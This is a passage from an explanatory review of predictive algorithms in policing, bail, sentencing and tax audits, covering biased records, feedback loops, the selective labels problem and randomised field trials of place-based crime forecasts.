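The Florida findings show how this can mislead an analyst who compares people with equal records. If police are 30% more likely to ticket a minority driver than a white driver at any given speed, then among drivers with two tickets each, the minority drivers have on average sped less. A model that treats their records as equal overestimates the minority drivers' speeding, yet an analyst who adjusted for past tickets would find no racial gap in the scores.

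Both sides can therefore be right about the numbers, because criminal history can account for most of a gap in scores and still reflect unequal enforcement. How much it reflects unequal enforcement depends on the offence. Police discover speeding and drug possession mainly by looking for them, whereas victims report most burglaries, so the number of patrols should affect burglary records less. The Lyft data measure the distortion for speeding in one state and give no estimate for violent crime.

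Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also claim that criminal history doesn't explain all of the gap. They reanalysed the COMPAS data using three methods that compare Black people with similar people of other races. One gives more weight to people whose characteristics are rare in their group, another discards people who have no close match, and the third is a machine-learning method called a causal forest. With criminal history, socio-economic status and location held equal, Black people's scores were 12% to 19% higher, and the difference for Hispanic people was 5% to 9%. The researchers also report that standard models trained on the data widened the racial gap.

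They describe the 12% to 19% as the effect of race itself, which is correct only if the matched people did not differ in anything else that affects a COMPAS score. Matching can adjust only for characteristics in the data, and the COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items. Like Chouldechova's simpler analysis of the Broward data, the result is still evidence against the claim that criminal history explains the whole gap.

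### Using race openly

If a ticket means something different for different groups, a formula that ignores race cannot account for the difference. Insurers usually raise a driver's premium after a speeding ticket, and List and colleagues suggest that insurers should consider race in setting the increase. With a 30% disparity, for instance, an insurer could count a minority driver's ticket as about 0.77 of a ticket (1 divided by 1.3).

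Cofone and Khern-am-nuai defend corrections of this kind against the objection that they endanger the public by making predictions less accurate. That accuracy is measured against rearrests. If rearrests are a skewed record of crime, a model that predicts them slightly worse may predict crime itself better. The argument is sound but hard to test. The Lyft app provides a measure of speeding that does not come from the police, but most crimes, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out, have no such measure, so nobody can say how large the correction should be.

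Under the correction, two drivers with the same tickets would also pay different premiums because of a protected trait. A minority driver whom officers had singled out would get the same discount as one whom they had treated fairly. An authority that distrusts its tickets could avoid these problems by collecting more reliable ones, for example from carefully placed cameras.

### Feedback loops

Skewed records do more damage when a system acts on its own forecasts and is then trained on the results. Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied this problem in Oakland, California, using PredPol, a product that forecasts where crime will occur. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, they gave its algorithm the police's drug-crime records for 2010 and generated a forecast for every day of 2011. They estimated actual drug use across the city from a national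 health survey and population data.

Estimated drug use was about even across races and spread widely over the city. But the forecasts would have sent police mainly to two poorer, largely non-white areas, where officers would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people. PredPol uses only the type, place and time of recorded crimes, so none of its inputs described a person. Lum said the algorithm had worked correctly, in that it had found the patterns in police records. When the simulation added the crimes that extra patrols would discover, the forecasts moved still further from the estimated drug use and kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods.

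*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains why with a model from probability theory. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour.

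Suppose police decide where to patrol each day by drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back, with red for neighbourhood A and black for B. Each time they find a crime, they add a ball of that neighbourhood's colour. A patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in either neighbourhood, but past policing has left 60 red balls and 40 black ones. Over the next 1,000 days, police make about 600 visits to A and find about 60 crimes, and make about 400 visits to B and find about 40. The urn now holds about 120 red balls and 80 black ones, so A still gets about 60% of the patrols and the new data appear to confirm the old. Chance will move this share up or down, but nothing draws it towards the correct 50%.

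Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the long-run result worse. With a rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get about 52% of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share instead approaches 100%, because B gains more balls per visit and each extra ball makes further visits more likely.

The shift can take an extremely long time, though. In this example, each time the number of red balls doubles, the ratio of black balls to red rises by only about 7% on average. If the neighbourhoods started with equal patrols, it would take billions of recorded crimes before B got 90% of them. The shift is much faster when crime rates differ more, or when the system discards old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with estimated drug incidents for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded crime, 3.69 a day in the first and 2.82 in the second. They removed each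 ball with a probability of 1% per round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn moved towards sending every patrol to the first area, which should have received 56.7%, its share of the estimated incidents.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, since people can call the police from a neighbourhood without patrols. If these reports and the crimes that police discover count equally, the formula in the paper gives the first Oakland area about 60% of the patrols, close to the correct share. But the formula assumes that residents everywhere report the same proportion of crimes, and few people call the police about drug use.

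Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction. When the officer finds a crime, she draws a second ball and adds the new record only if its colour differs from the first. In the example with equal crime rates, she would keep 24 records from each place, which is 40% of the 60 crimes found in A and 60% of the 40 found in B. Each discovery therefore counts for less in places that police visit more often. Police can filter the data this way without altering the software. In 300 simulated year-long runs of PredPol, the filter brought the forecasts close to the correct ratio, although they still fluctuated a good deal.

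The correction accounts for how often officers visit an area, but not for what they do there. It assumes that patrols find crime at the true rate everywhere. If officers in A search more pockets per hour, or ticket minority drivers more readily than others driving at the same speed, as officers in Florida did, the correction won't remove the extra records. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail without this assumption. Their model also covers only two areas and a simple count of crimes. Neither the model nor the Oakland simulation involved observing real officers, but a randomised trial in Los Angeles has compared actual arrests by race.

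A feedback loop can also form around one person. Suppose two drivers each speed on one trip in ten, and a risk score leads police to check one of them on 20 trips and the other on 10. The first will get about two tickets and the second about one, which seems to justify the score. Dividing tickets by checks would show that they speed equally often, but police would need a record of every check that found no speeding. As Cai and colleagues note, violations that lead to no police action usually leave no record.

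### Tax audits and the choice of label

The IRS audits a random sample of tax returns almost line by line, so it has some records that don't depend on whom it suspected. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies how the agency selects people to audit, using nearly 72,000 of these random audits and data on 148 million returns and 780,000 audits.

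"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" estimates that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although its selection process does not use race. The estimate is a range because race had to be inferred from names and addresses, and one method tends to understate the gap while another tends to overstate it. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts, so differences in underreporting do not fully explain the gap.

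Elzayn and colleagues then trained their own models on the random audits, changing only the label. One model predicted how much a person had overclaimed in credits, the target of the IRS's main programme for these claimants. Another predicted the total tax a person had failed to report, from any source. The researchers also worked out whom the IRS would audit if it knew the true amounts in advance. They kept the overall share of claimants audited the same in every simulation.

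| How the IRS chooses among claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual audits, tax year 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Highest predicted unreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest actual unreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the label reversed the gap. Large overclaims of credits usually involve a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, and this error is more common among Black claimants. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people cannot claim an unmarried partner's child, and fewer Black Americans are married. The largest amounts of unreported tax come from people with substantial business income who hide so much of it that they appear poor enough to qualify for the credit, and these people are disproportionately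 not Black.

The racial gap is wider for predicted overclaims than for actual ones, so the model's errors add to it at Black claimants' expense. Missing data may contribute, because the birth records that the IRS uses to check claims for children are more likely to lack the father's details when the taxpayer is Black. An empty field can therefore act as a proxy for race.

Using the other label would raise the share of audits that go to returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. Auditing one of these returns costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other returns from claimants, so the total cost would increase almost tenfold if the number of audits stayed the same. The additional tax would more than cover this, because the average audited return would contain about $10,200 of unreported tax instead of $6,000. However, *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black,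 2022), an earlier study with the IRS, found that a narrow focus on return on investment can make the distribution of audits between income groups less fair. It also found that more flexible machine-learning methods moved audits from high earners to people on middle incomes.

A traffic authority has to make the same kind of choice about what to predict. A model trained to predict any speeding ticket will flag people who pass many cameras on wide roads. A model trained to predict speeds of 30 km/h over the limit, measured on a random sample of roads, might flag quite different drivers. Neither label is neutral, but the authority can compare who would bear the burden of each before choosing one.

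The head of the IRS acknowledged the racial disparity in 2023. The agency has since cut the number of these audits, adopted a new scoring model and begun work on two machine-learning pilots, one aimed at business expenses. In May 2025, TIGTA found that the IRS had not yet set measurable goals for reducing the disparity. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, later laws have cancelled or blocked about two-thirds of the extra money Congress gave the agency in 2022, so more expensive audits will also be harder to pay for.

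## Algorithms compared with police officers and judges

Police officers and other officials made the stops, arrests and audits that skew the training data, and they will keep making them if nobody builds a model. Defenders of prediction therefore compare a model with these officials' guesses.

Police officers' guesses about which drivers to search are often poor. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 60 million stops by state patrols in 20 American states. It compared how often officers searched drivers of each race with how often the searches found contraband, and concluded that officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the New York City judges who decide on detention before trial make systematic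 errors about defendants' risk, Courthouse News reported. Research since the 1950s has found that statistical models predict better than people, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). However, untrained people predicted almost as well as the risk tool COMPAS when they had a short list of useful facts. Defenders of algorithms also argue that bias is easier to fix in an algorithm than in a person.

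### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gave economists a theoretical reason to take forecasts seriously. Most policy research studies cause and effect, such as whether more patrols would reduce speeding. But some decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only the chance of rain, because the umbrella won't change it. By contrast, a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought has to know whether rain dances cause rain.

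In their notation, *X*₀ is the decision, *Y* is the outcome and π is the payoff, which depends on both. A change in the decision affects the payoff in two ways:

dπ/d*X*₀ = ∂π/∂*X*₀ + (∂π/∂*Y*)(∂*Y*/∂*X*₀)

The first term is the direct benefit of the decision. Estimating it requires a prediction because the benefit depends on *Y*, as an umbrella is useful only if it rains. The second term is the benefit of changing the outcome, and estimating it requires knowledge of causes. The second term is zero for an umbrella, and the first is zero for a rain dance.

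Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. A patient who dies within a year has endured a painful operation for little benefit. They trained a model to predict these deaths on 65,395 patients, using 3,305 features from their insurance claims, and tested it on 32,695 others. They estimated that operating on other eligible patients instead of the 10% with the highest predicted risk of death would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year. They named bail as another decision that depends on a prediction, because a judge has to predict what a defendant will do if released.

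Wang and colleagues reply that few real decisions resemble the choice to carry an umbrella. The surgery plan would postpone operations for 38,533 patients who would have survived, nearly four for each futile operation avoided. The model predicts who will die, not who would benefit most from a new hip. Bail decisions can change the outcome. A higher bail amount can make a defendant more likely to reoffend, and a reminder of the court date makes people less likely to miss it. A judge who has only a risk score may never consider sending a reminder. Wang and colleagues say they have found no problem for which a forecast alone identifies the best intervention.

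Their reply works best where officials can still choose between several responses. A patrol car at the roadside slows traffic, so a forecast of where people will speed does not show where a patrol would prevent the most speeding. But an officer deciding whether to search a man's jacket cannot change what is already in it, so a prediction of what it contains gives her most of the information she needs.

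### A checklist for street stops

Under New York's stop-and-frisk programme, police stopped people in public on suspicion of a crime, patted many of them down, and filled in a detailed form about each stop. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, studied the stops in which officers suspected illegal possession of a weapon. They trained a model on 301,513 stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested it on 288,158 from 2011 and 2012. The model used facts available just before each stop, such as the time and place, the person's race, apparent age and build, the officer's reasons for suspicion, and how often stops nearby had found weapons the year before.

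Officers found a weapon in only 3% of the test stops, and the model estimated the chance of finding one at below 1% for 43% of the stops. The 6% of stops it ranked highest accounted for half of the weapons found, and the top 58% accounted for 90%. These figures imply that about one in four of the top-ranked stops found a weapon. The model's AUC was 0.83, well above the 0.64 to 0.73 of common pretrial tools. One likely reason is that it predicted what someone was carrying at that moment, while the pretrial tools predict conduct over the following months or years.

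Making only the stops most likely to find a weapon would also have reduced the racial imbalance. Black people made up 61% of those stopped, but 44% of those in the 10% of stops that the model ranked highest. Officers found weapons on 2.5% of the Black people they stopped and 11% of the white people. Much of this difference arose because police made many stops on weak evidence in mostly Black and Hispanic areas, especially in public housing. But Goel and colleagues estimate that white people stopped in the same circumstances as the Black people would have had a weapon 3.8% of the time, which suggests that officers also needed less evidence to stop a Black person.

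An officer on the street cannot work through a formula with thousands of terms, so the researchers derived a checklist. They started with 18 reasons for suspicion listed on the police form and required that each could only raise the score. Thirteen of them, including "furtive movements", turned out to add nothing. After rounding, three remained:

- a suspicious object (3 points)
- a suspicious bulge (1 point)
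- the sights and sounds of criminal activity (1 point)

The officer adds up the points and makes the stop only if the total reaches the threshold for the area. If the threshold were 2, for example, a bulge alone would not justify a stop, but a suspicious object would. With this checklist, police could have found half the weapons by making 8% of the stops, compared with 6% for the full model. The thresholds tended to be higher in high-crime, mostly minority areas, where officers had made the most fruitless stops.

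The benefit to public safety is less clear. About 77% of the weapons that police found from 2008 to 2012 were knives, and 12% were guns. Officers filled in the form after the stop, so an officer who had just found a knife may have been more likely to report noticing a suspicious object beforehand. This would make the checklist look more accurate than it would be in use.

Police stops also became much more accurate without the model. After courts criticised the programme and New York elected a mayor who opposed it, officers made 88% fewer weapon stops in the last four months of 2013 than in the same months of 2012. The share that found a weapon rose from 3% to 11%. Goel and colleagues estimate that if their model had chosen the same number of stops, 17% would have found a weapon, so officers achieved more than half of the model's estimated improvement by stopping fewer people. Giving up most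 such stops may be an even simpler alternative. Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and colleagues found in *Identifying and Measuring Excessive and Discriminatory Policing* that pedestrian stops in New York and traffic stops in Nashville fell disproportionately on communities of colour without achieving their stated safety goals.

### Simulated bail decisions

The other well-known comparison is with New York judges, who decide soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the records of more than 750,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013. Its model used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race or sex.

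Judges released about half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and police rearrested more than 60% of those released. In the simulation's headline figures, "crime" means failing to appear in court, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider. By that measure, a city that let the model decide whom to jail could reduce crime by about 25% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without more crime. It could do this while also reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail.

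### The outcomes nobody sees

Both studies face what computer scientists call the selective labels problem. Nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, or whether a man an officer let walk past had a knife. The records therefore contain outcomes only for people whom a judge released or an officer stopped, and these people may differ from the rest in ways that the records don't show.

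Goel and colleagues avoid the problem by letting their model cancel stops but not add them. An officer first decides as usual whether she would stop someone, and only then checks the score, so the study has a recorded result for every stop the model would cancel. The study therefore supports making fewer stops, but it doesn't show how well the model would identify armed people whom officers ignore. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* also estimates what would happen if judges released people whom they actually jailed, which is harder.

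One test of the model uses differences between judges who receive similar cases. Suppose that for every 100 defendants, lenient judges release 90, of whom 18 miss court, and strict judges release 80, of whom 14 miss court. The test starts with the 90 defendants released by the lenient judges, whose outcomes are all known, and uses the model's scores to select the ten with the highest risk for jail. If seven of those ten missed court, 11 absences remain among the other 80, three fewer than under the strict judges. This comparison does not require guessing whether jailed defendants would have missed court. In the New York data, the model did better than the stricter judges on this test.

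The test can show only which additional defendants a lenient judge should jail. To estimate the effect of releasing people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to assume that these people would behave much like released defendants with similar records. That assumption may be wrong if judges notice something the records omit, such as a threat made in the courtroom. The jailed defendants would then be more dangerous than their records suggest, and the 25% and 42% estimates would be too high. So the evidence that judges rank defendants badly is stronger than the estimate of how much a city would gain.

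A judge may also have aims other than preventing missed court dates, such as keeping a parent with a young child. If the judge releases a defendant for that reason, the model would count the release as a mistake even if the judge had predicted the risk correctly.

### What happened when judges received scores

Both simulations also assume that officials follow the model, but in practice a score is one of several things that influence them. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that researchers should study a predictive system as a change in policy as well as a forecast. Wang and all three of Wang's co-authors also helped to write that paper.

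Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. In the following months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to research by the law professor Megan Stevenson that The Intercept (2020) reported. By the start of 2016, more than half of this increase had disappeared as judges returned to their old habits. The effect on jailing was even smaller, presumably because some of the defendants would have paid bail anyway. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by only four. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and crime before trial increased along with releases, and that the law had no effect on racial gaps in detention once she allowed for regional trends.

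The economist Alex Albright used the same law to study why judges responded at all. Kentucky had calculated risk scores since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants whose scores were below a cut-off. The recommendation contained no new information about risk, so it should not have affected judges who cared only about accurate predictions. Albright compared defendants on either side of the cut-off, before and after the change, and found that the recommendation increased lenient bail by about 50%. It probably did so by protecting judges from blame, since a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point to the official advice. But judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

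Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing across the state in 2002. Judges used them, but *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) did not find the promised benefits: public safety did not detectably improve, and imprisonment did not fall. An earlier version of the research reports that defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

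Many of the judges' departures from the scores involved young defendants. Youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency. They continued to do so, though not enough to offset the scores' effect. After the change, defendants under 23 were four percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences grew 12% longer relative to those of older defendants, The Washington Informer reported. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, judges who followed the scores strictly would have imprisoned fewer people overall but given young people longer sentences. A judge who departs from a 19-year-old's score may agree that the defendant is likely to reoffend but consider him less to blame because of his age.

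Racial gaps did not widen across Virginia as a whole. They did widen among the judges who relied most on the scores, according to *Virginia Judges, 1; Artificial Intelligence, 0*, a summary of the study on the blog Bacon's Rebellion.

The same kind of score can also influence a judge differently depending on the defendant. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read invented cases, and some judges also saw an estimate of the defendant's risk. The estimate reduced the probability of jail for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4%, but raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8% to 61.2%. Judges may treat a poor defendant's background as a reason for leniency until a risk score leads them to see it as a sign of danger. However, the judges' decisions in this experiment had no real consequences.

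Judges' power to override a score is supposed to let them correct its mistakes. Economists who studied bail judges with this power found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information that it lacked. Forbidding overrides would prevent many mistakes, but it would also prevent the 10% from making their corrections and lead to the long sentences for young people that Virginia's judges resisted.

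Results also vary by place. An opinion article in The Hill reports that pretrial detention fell sharply in New Jersey after the state adopted risk scores, but rose in Lucas County, Ohio. New Jersey had also nearly abolished money bail, so the scores alone do not explain the drop there.

Defenders can answer that these are failures of particular tools and of the way officials introduced them. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) argue that algorithms in criminal justice have failed because people built them badly, and that better ones are possible. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculate that algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education could each provide a "free lunch", benefiting the public at no net cost to the government. They call for more development and careful evaluation, and do not recommend adopting the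 algorithms everywhere based on these numbers. This caution is justified, because a better model would not by itself have stopped Kentucky's judges from going back to their old habits. Even if a simulation shows that a model ranks people better than judges do, researchers must study judges who have the model to learn whether fewer people end up in jail or fewer commit crimes.

### Scoring people whom nobody suspects

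In the New York street stops, the most useful information was something an officer had seen or heard. The bail model used the charges and criminal records of people whom police had already arrested. Neither study began with the general public, and a model's accuracy would be different there even if it distinguished people who will break a rule from people who won't just as well.

The 6% of stops that Goel and colleagues' model ranked highest included half of the people with weapons and about 4.6% of the people without them, so a high rank multiplied the odds of finding a weapon by about 11. Officers had already raised the chance to 3% by choosing whom to stop, and the model raised it to about 25% for the stops it ranked highest. If one pedestrian in 1,000 carried an illegal weapon, a model that ranked all pedestrians as well as this one ranked stops would raise the chance to only about 1%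 for the people it flagged. A real model would probably do worse, because it would lack officers' observations, such as a suspicious bulge, for people no officer has watched.

*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) points out that the people police stopped in New York were not representative of the city's population, because patrol levels and police practice varied by precinct, and individual officers may have been biased. A model that treats racial groups equally among people who were stopped may still treat those groups unequally in the city as a whole.

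The closest equivalent for traffic would be a checklist of things an officer can see, such as a car weaving between lanes or overtaking on a bend. The New York results give some reason to think that such a list could reduce pointless stops. They provide little evidence about a score based on a driver's age, address, type of car and travel patterns.

The comparison with human judgment also has less force outside the courtroom. Someone has to decide whether to release each arrested defendant, so refusing to use a model leaves the decision to a judge's prediction. Traffic enforcement doesn't require a prediction about every licensed driver. If the traffic authority does not score a driver, usually no official makes any guess about her until she does something that a camera or an officer can observe. Officers do already choose which passing cars to stop, and a model might choose better. A fair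 test would need speed records, such as phone or roadside camera data, for the cars that officers let pass.

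## Randomised trials of prediction in policing

Researchers can only estimate from records of past stops and bail decisions what would happen if officials followed a model. In a randomised trial, officials follow the model at places or times chosen at random. A trial can also measure whether acting on a forecast reduces crime. Precision, or the hit rate, does not measure this, because a forecast of speeding looks wrong if the patrol it prompts makes drivers slow down. A traffic authority could toss a coin each morning to decide whether patrols follow the model or a sergeant's choice, and then compare speeds on the two kinds of day.

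Police in three American cities have run trials like this with forecasts of places, mostly for burglary and car crime.

### Shreveport

In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, used a statistical model to estimate the chance of at least one property crime in the coming month in each 400-by-400-foot square of a grid. Officers' maps showed squares above 40% in orange and above 60% in red. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) reports on a trial in which the department randomly chose three of six districts to use these maps. The other three sent their extra patrols to places where crimes had recently clustered. Both groups had overtime money, so the trial compared two ways of choosing where to spend it.

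Over seven months, property crime fell by about 40 offences per district where officers had the forecasts and by 24 elsewhere, compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 had a standard error of 53.6, so the true effect could plausibly range from about 120 fewer crimes per district to about 90 more. The trial had a good chance of detecting only a fall in crime of around 30% or more.

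The trial therefore doesn't show that the forecasts were useless. It also didn't test them under consistent conditions. Commanders never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on what officers should do in the marked squares. Two districts concentrated on people with serious criminal records and the third on drugs, and total overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month to about 400. In the two districts that focused on people with records, crime fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts during the first four months, when officers worked the most hours. But Hunt and colleagues found this by examining parts of the data after they had the overall result, and crime in the two groups of districts had diverged by as much several times in the previous five years.

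The forecasts may also have added little to what officers already knew. The marked squares hardly changed from month to month, and the researchers saw officers look at a new map and say they already knew where the hot spots were.

### Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested the algorithm that Lum and Isaac later ran on Oakland's drug records. It borrows a model of earthquakes, in which each shock can set off aftershocks nearby. The expected rate of crime in square *n* at time *t* is

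λₙ(*t*) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's usual rate, estimated from the past year, and the sum runs over earlier crimes in that square, at times *t*ᵢ. Each crime sets off θ further crimes on average, and ω determines how quickly the extra risk fades. A burglary therefore temporarily raises the forecast for its square.

The algorithm and a police analyst each chose 20 squares, 150 metres wide, usually for each 12-hour shift. In Kent, in England, the police only compared the two sets of choices and sent no patrols. In three divisions of the Los Angeles police, chance decided each day which map officers would get, over 510 days in total. The officers did not know that there were two kinds of map. These are the shares of crimes that fell inside the chosen squares when officers did not have that map:

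| | Algorithm | Analyst | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The algorithm clearly forecast crime better than the analyst. Part of its advantage may have come from marking the same places for longer. In Southwest, 62% of the algorithm's squares were still marked 30 days later, compared with 3% of the squares chosen by the analyst, who tended to follow the latest crimes. A map based on a simple count of the past year's crimes would also have changed little, but the researchers did not compare the algorithm with one. They did compare it with maps of crimes from the last three and seven days.

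The trial is best known for a 7.4% fall in crime. Mohler and colleagues estimated this from how crime varied with the time officers spent in the squares, not by comparing days with the algorithm's map to days with the analysts' maps. On days with the algorithm's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that amounts to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4%. The same calculation for the analysts' maps gives a fall of about 3.5%, which could be due to chance.

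But officers went to the squares when they had time to spare, so the amount of time they spent there was not randomised. They probably had less spare time on days with many emergency calls, so more crime could have caused less patrolling, rather than the reverse.

The paper's crime counts allow a comparison that avoids this problem. Foothill division had 346 crimes on 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. Southwest had 981 crimes with the algorithm's map and 986 with the analyst's, over 117 days each. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day with the algorithm's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. Altogether, crime was about 1% lower on the algorithm's days, but chance could produce a gap of several per cent in either direction. The algorithm may have a modest advantage, but the trial did not demonstrate one.

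Two of the researchers have since conceded, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), that the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to programme evaluations, nevertheless describes the difference between the two as statistically significant.

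The 2015 paper discloses that Mohler and Brantingham founded PredPol, the company that sold such forecasts, and that three of their five co-authors sat on its advisory board. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police.

### Philadelphia

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested HunchLab, a software product in which the researchers had no financial interest. They randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. In one group, officers heard at roll call which three blocks the software had picked for that shift. Another group also had a marked police car assigned to those blocks, and another had an unmarked car. The last group worked as usual, without the software. The police tried this against property crime for three months in summer 2015 and then, with the districts reshuffled, against violent crime for three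 months in the winter.

Property crime in and around the chosen blocks was 31% lower in the districts that used marked cars than in the control districts, but the 95% interval runs from 73% lower to 78% higher. Roll-call briefings and unmarked cars produced no reduction. Violent crime was higher in all three groups than in the control districts, but there were too few crimes to conclude much from this, with only 24 violent crimes in three months in the forecast areas of the five control districts.

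Ratcliffe and colleagues consider the property result modest but encouraging, while CrimeSolutions rates the programme "No Effects". Even if the 31% reduction is real, it amounts to only about 21 crimes, because the forecast areas in the control districts had 68 property crimes during the summer phase. Five cars working eight hours a day for 90 days would spend about 170 hours on each crime prevented. The true figure may be lower, because property crime also seemed to fall in the eight hours after the cars left, although that result too could be due to chance.

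The trial cannot show how much the forecasts contributed. The marked-car districts had both the software and a dedicated car, and the control districts had neither, so a car sent to blocks that a sergeant picked might have done as well. The software was also at a disadvantage. It had to choose three blocks in every district, however quiet, and it varied its choices slightly because police in another city had got bored of returning to the same place.

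A forecast for an area as small as a single block may suit a patrol officer, but it makes any such trial difficult because few crimes happen there whether or not police come. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020, *Was the pope to blame?*) examined other ways to design the experiment. Only one had an acceptable chance of detecting an effect, and it used larger areas with more crime.

### Why a low hit rate can accompany a fall in crime

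The best-known evidence against place-based forecasts is the low hit rate reported in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). Sankin and Mattu checked 23,631 forecasts from 2018 that PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021) made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 (under 0.5%) matched a reported crime of the predicted type. The journalists left out every location that police had visited, because a visit might have prevented the crime (The Markup, *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software*, 2023).

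The hit rate in Los Angeles was not much higher than in Plainfield. On the 117 days when officers in Southwest had the analyst's map, the algorithm chose 4,680 squares, and 46 crimes occurred in them, about one for every hundred squares. Yet the algorithm's forecasts captured more than twice the share of crime that the analyst's did. Precision was low mainly because very few blocks have a burglary or car theft in any given 12 hours. To judge the Plainfield forecasts, one would need to know how often squares chosen at random, or by a local officer, would have matched a crime.

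Patrols can prevent crime even when nearly every forecast is a false alarm. In the same way, a police car parked every day at a junction that has two serious crashes a year may prevent one of them, even though on almost all of those days no crash would have happened. Whether that justifies the officer's time depends on what else she could have done with it.

A low share of crime inside the squares limits what patrols can achieve there. If officers in Southwest had prevented every crime in the algorithm's squares, crime in the division would have fallen by 4.7%. For the trial's estimated reduction of 7.4% to hold in Southwest, patrols must also have deterred crime outside the squares. Mohler and colleagues think this happens, because an offender who sees an officer may lie low for hours. The evidence of an effect inside the squares is weak, however. The squares had 46 crimes on the days when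 officers lacked the algorithm's map and 38 on the same number of days when officers had it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Forecasts with a low hit rate may still reduce crime. But if crime falls, the forecasts may not be the cause, because police might get the same benefit by sending the same cars to last year's worst blocks. No trial in the three cities compared these two approaches with enough crimes to show whether forecasts reduce crime more.

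### Arrests by race

Brantingham and colleagues used the Los Angeles trial to look for the racial effects that Lum and Isaac's simulation had suggested. They compared arrests of Black, Latino and white people on days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's. They found no significant difference in the groups' shares of arrests, either across the three divisions or inside the chosen squares. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise.

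However, there were roughly twice as many arrests in squares chosen by the algorithm as in those chosen by analysts. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of crimes in the algorithm's squares. Arrests per reported crime were about the same for both methods in two divisions, and lower for the algorithm in Foothill (8.5% compared with 14.9%). The doubling in arrests may matter more to people who live in those squares than the rate per reported crime.

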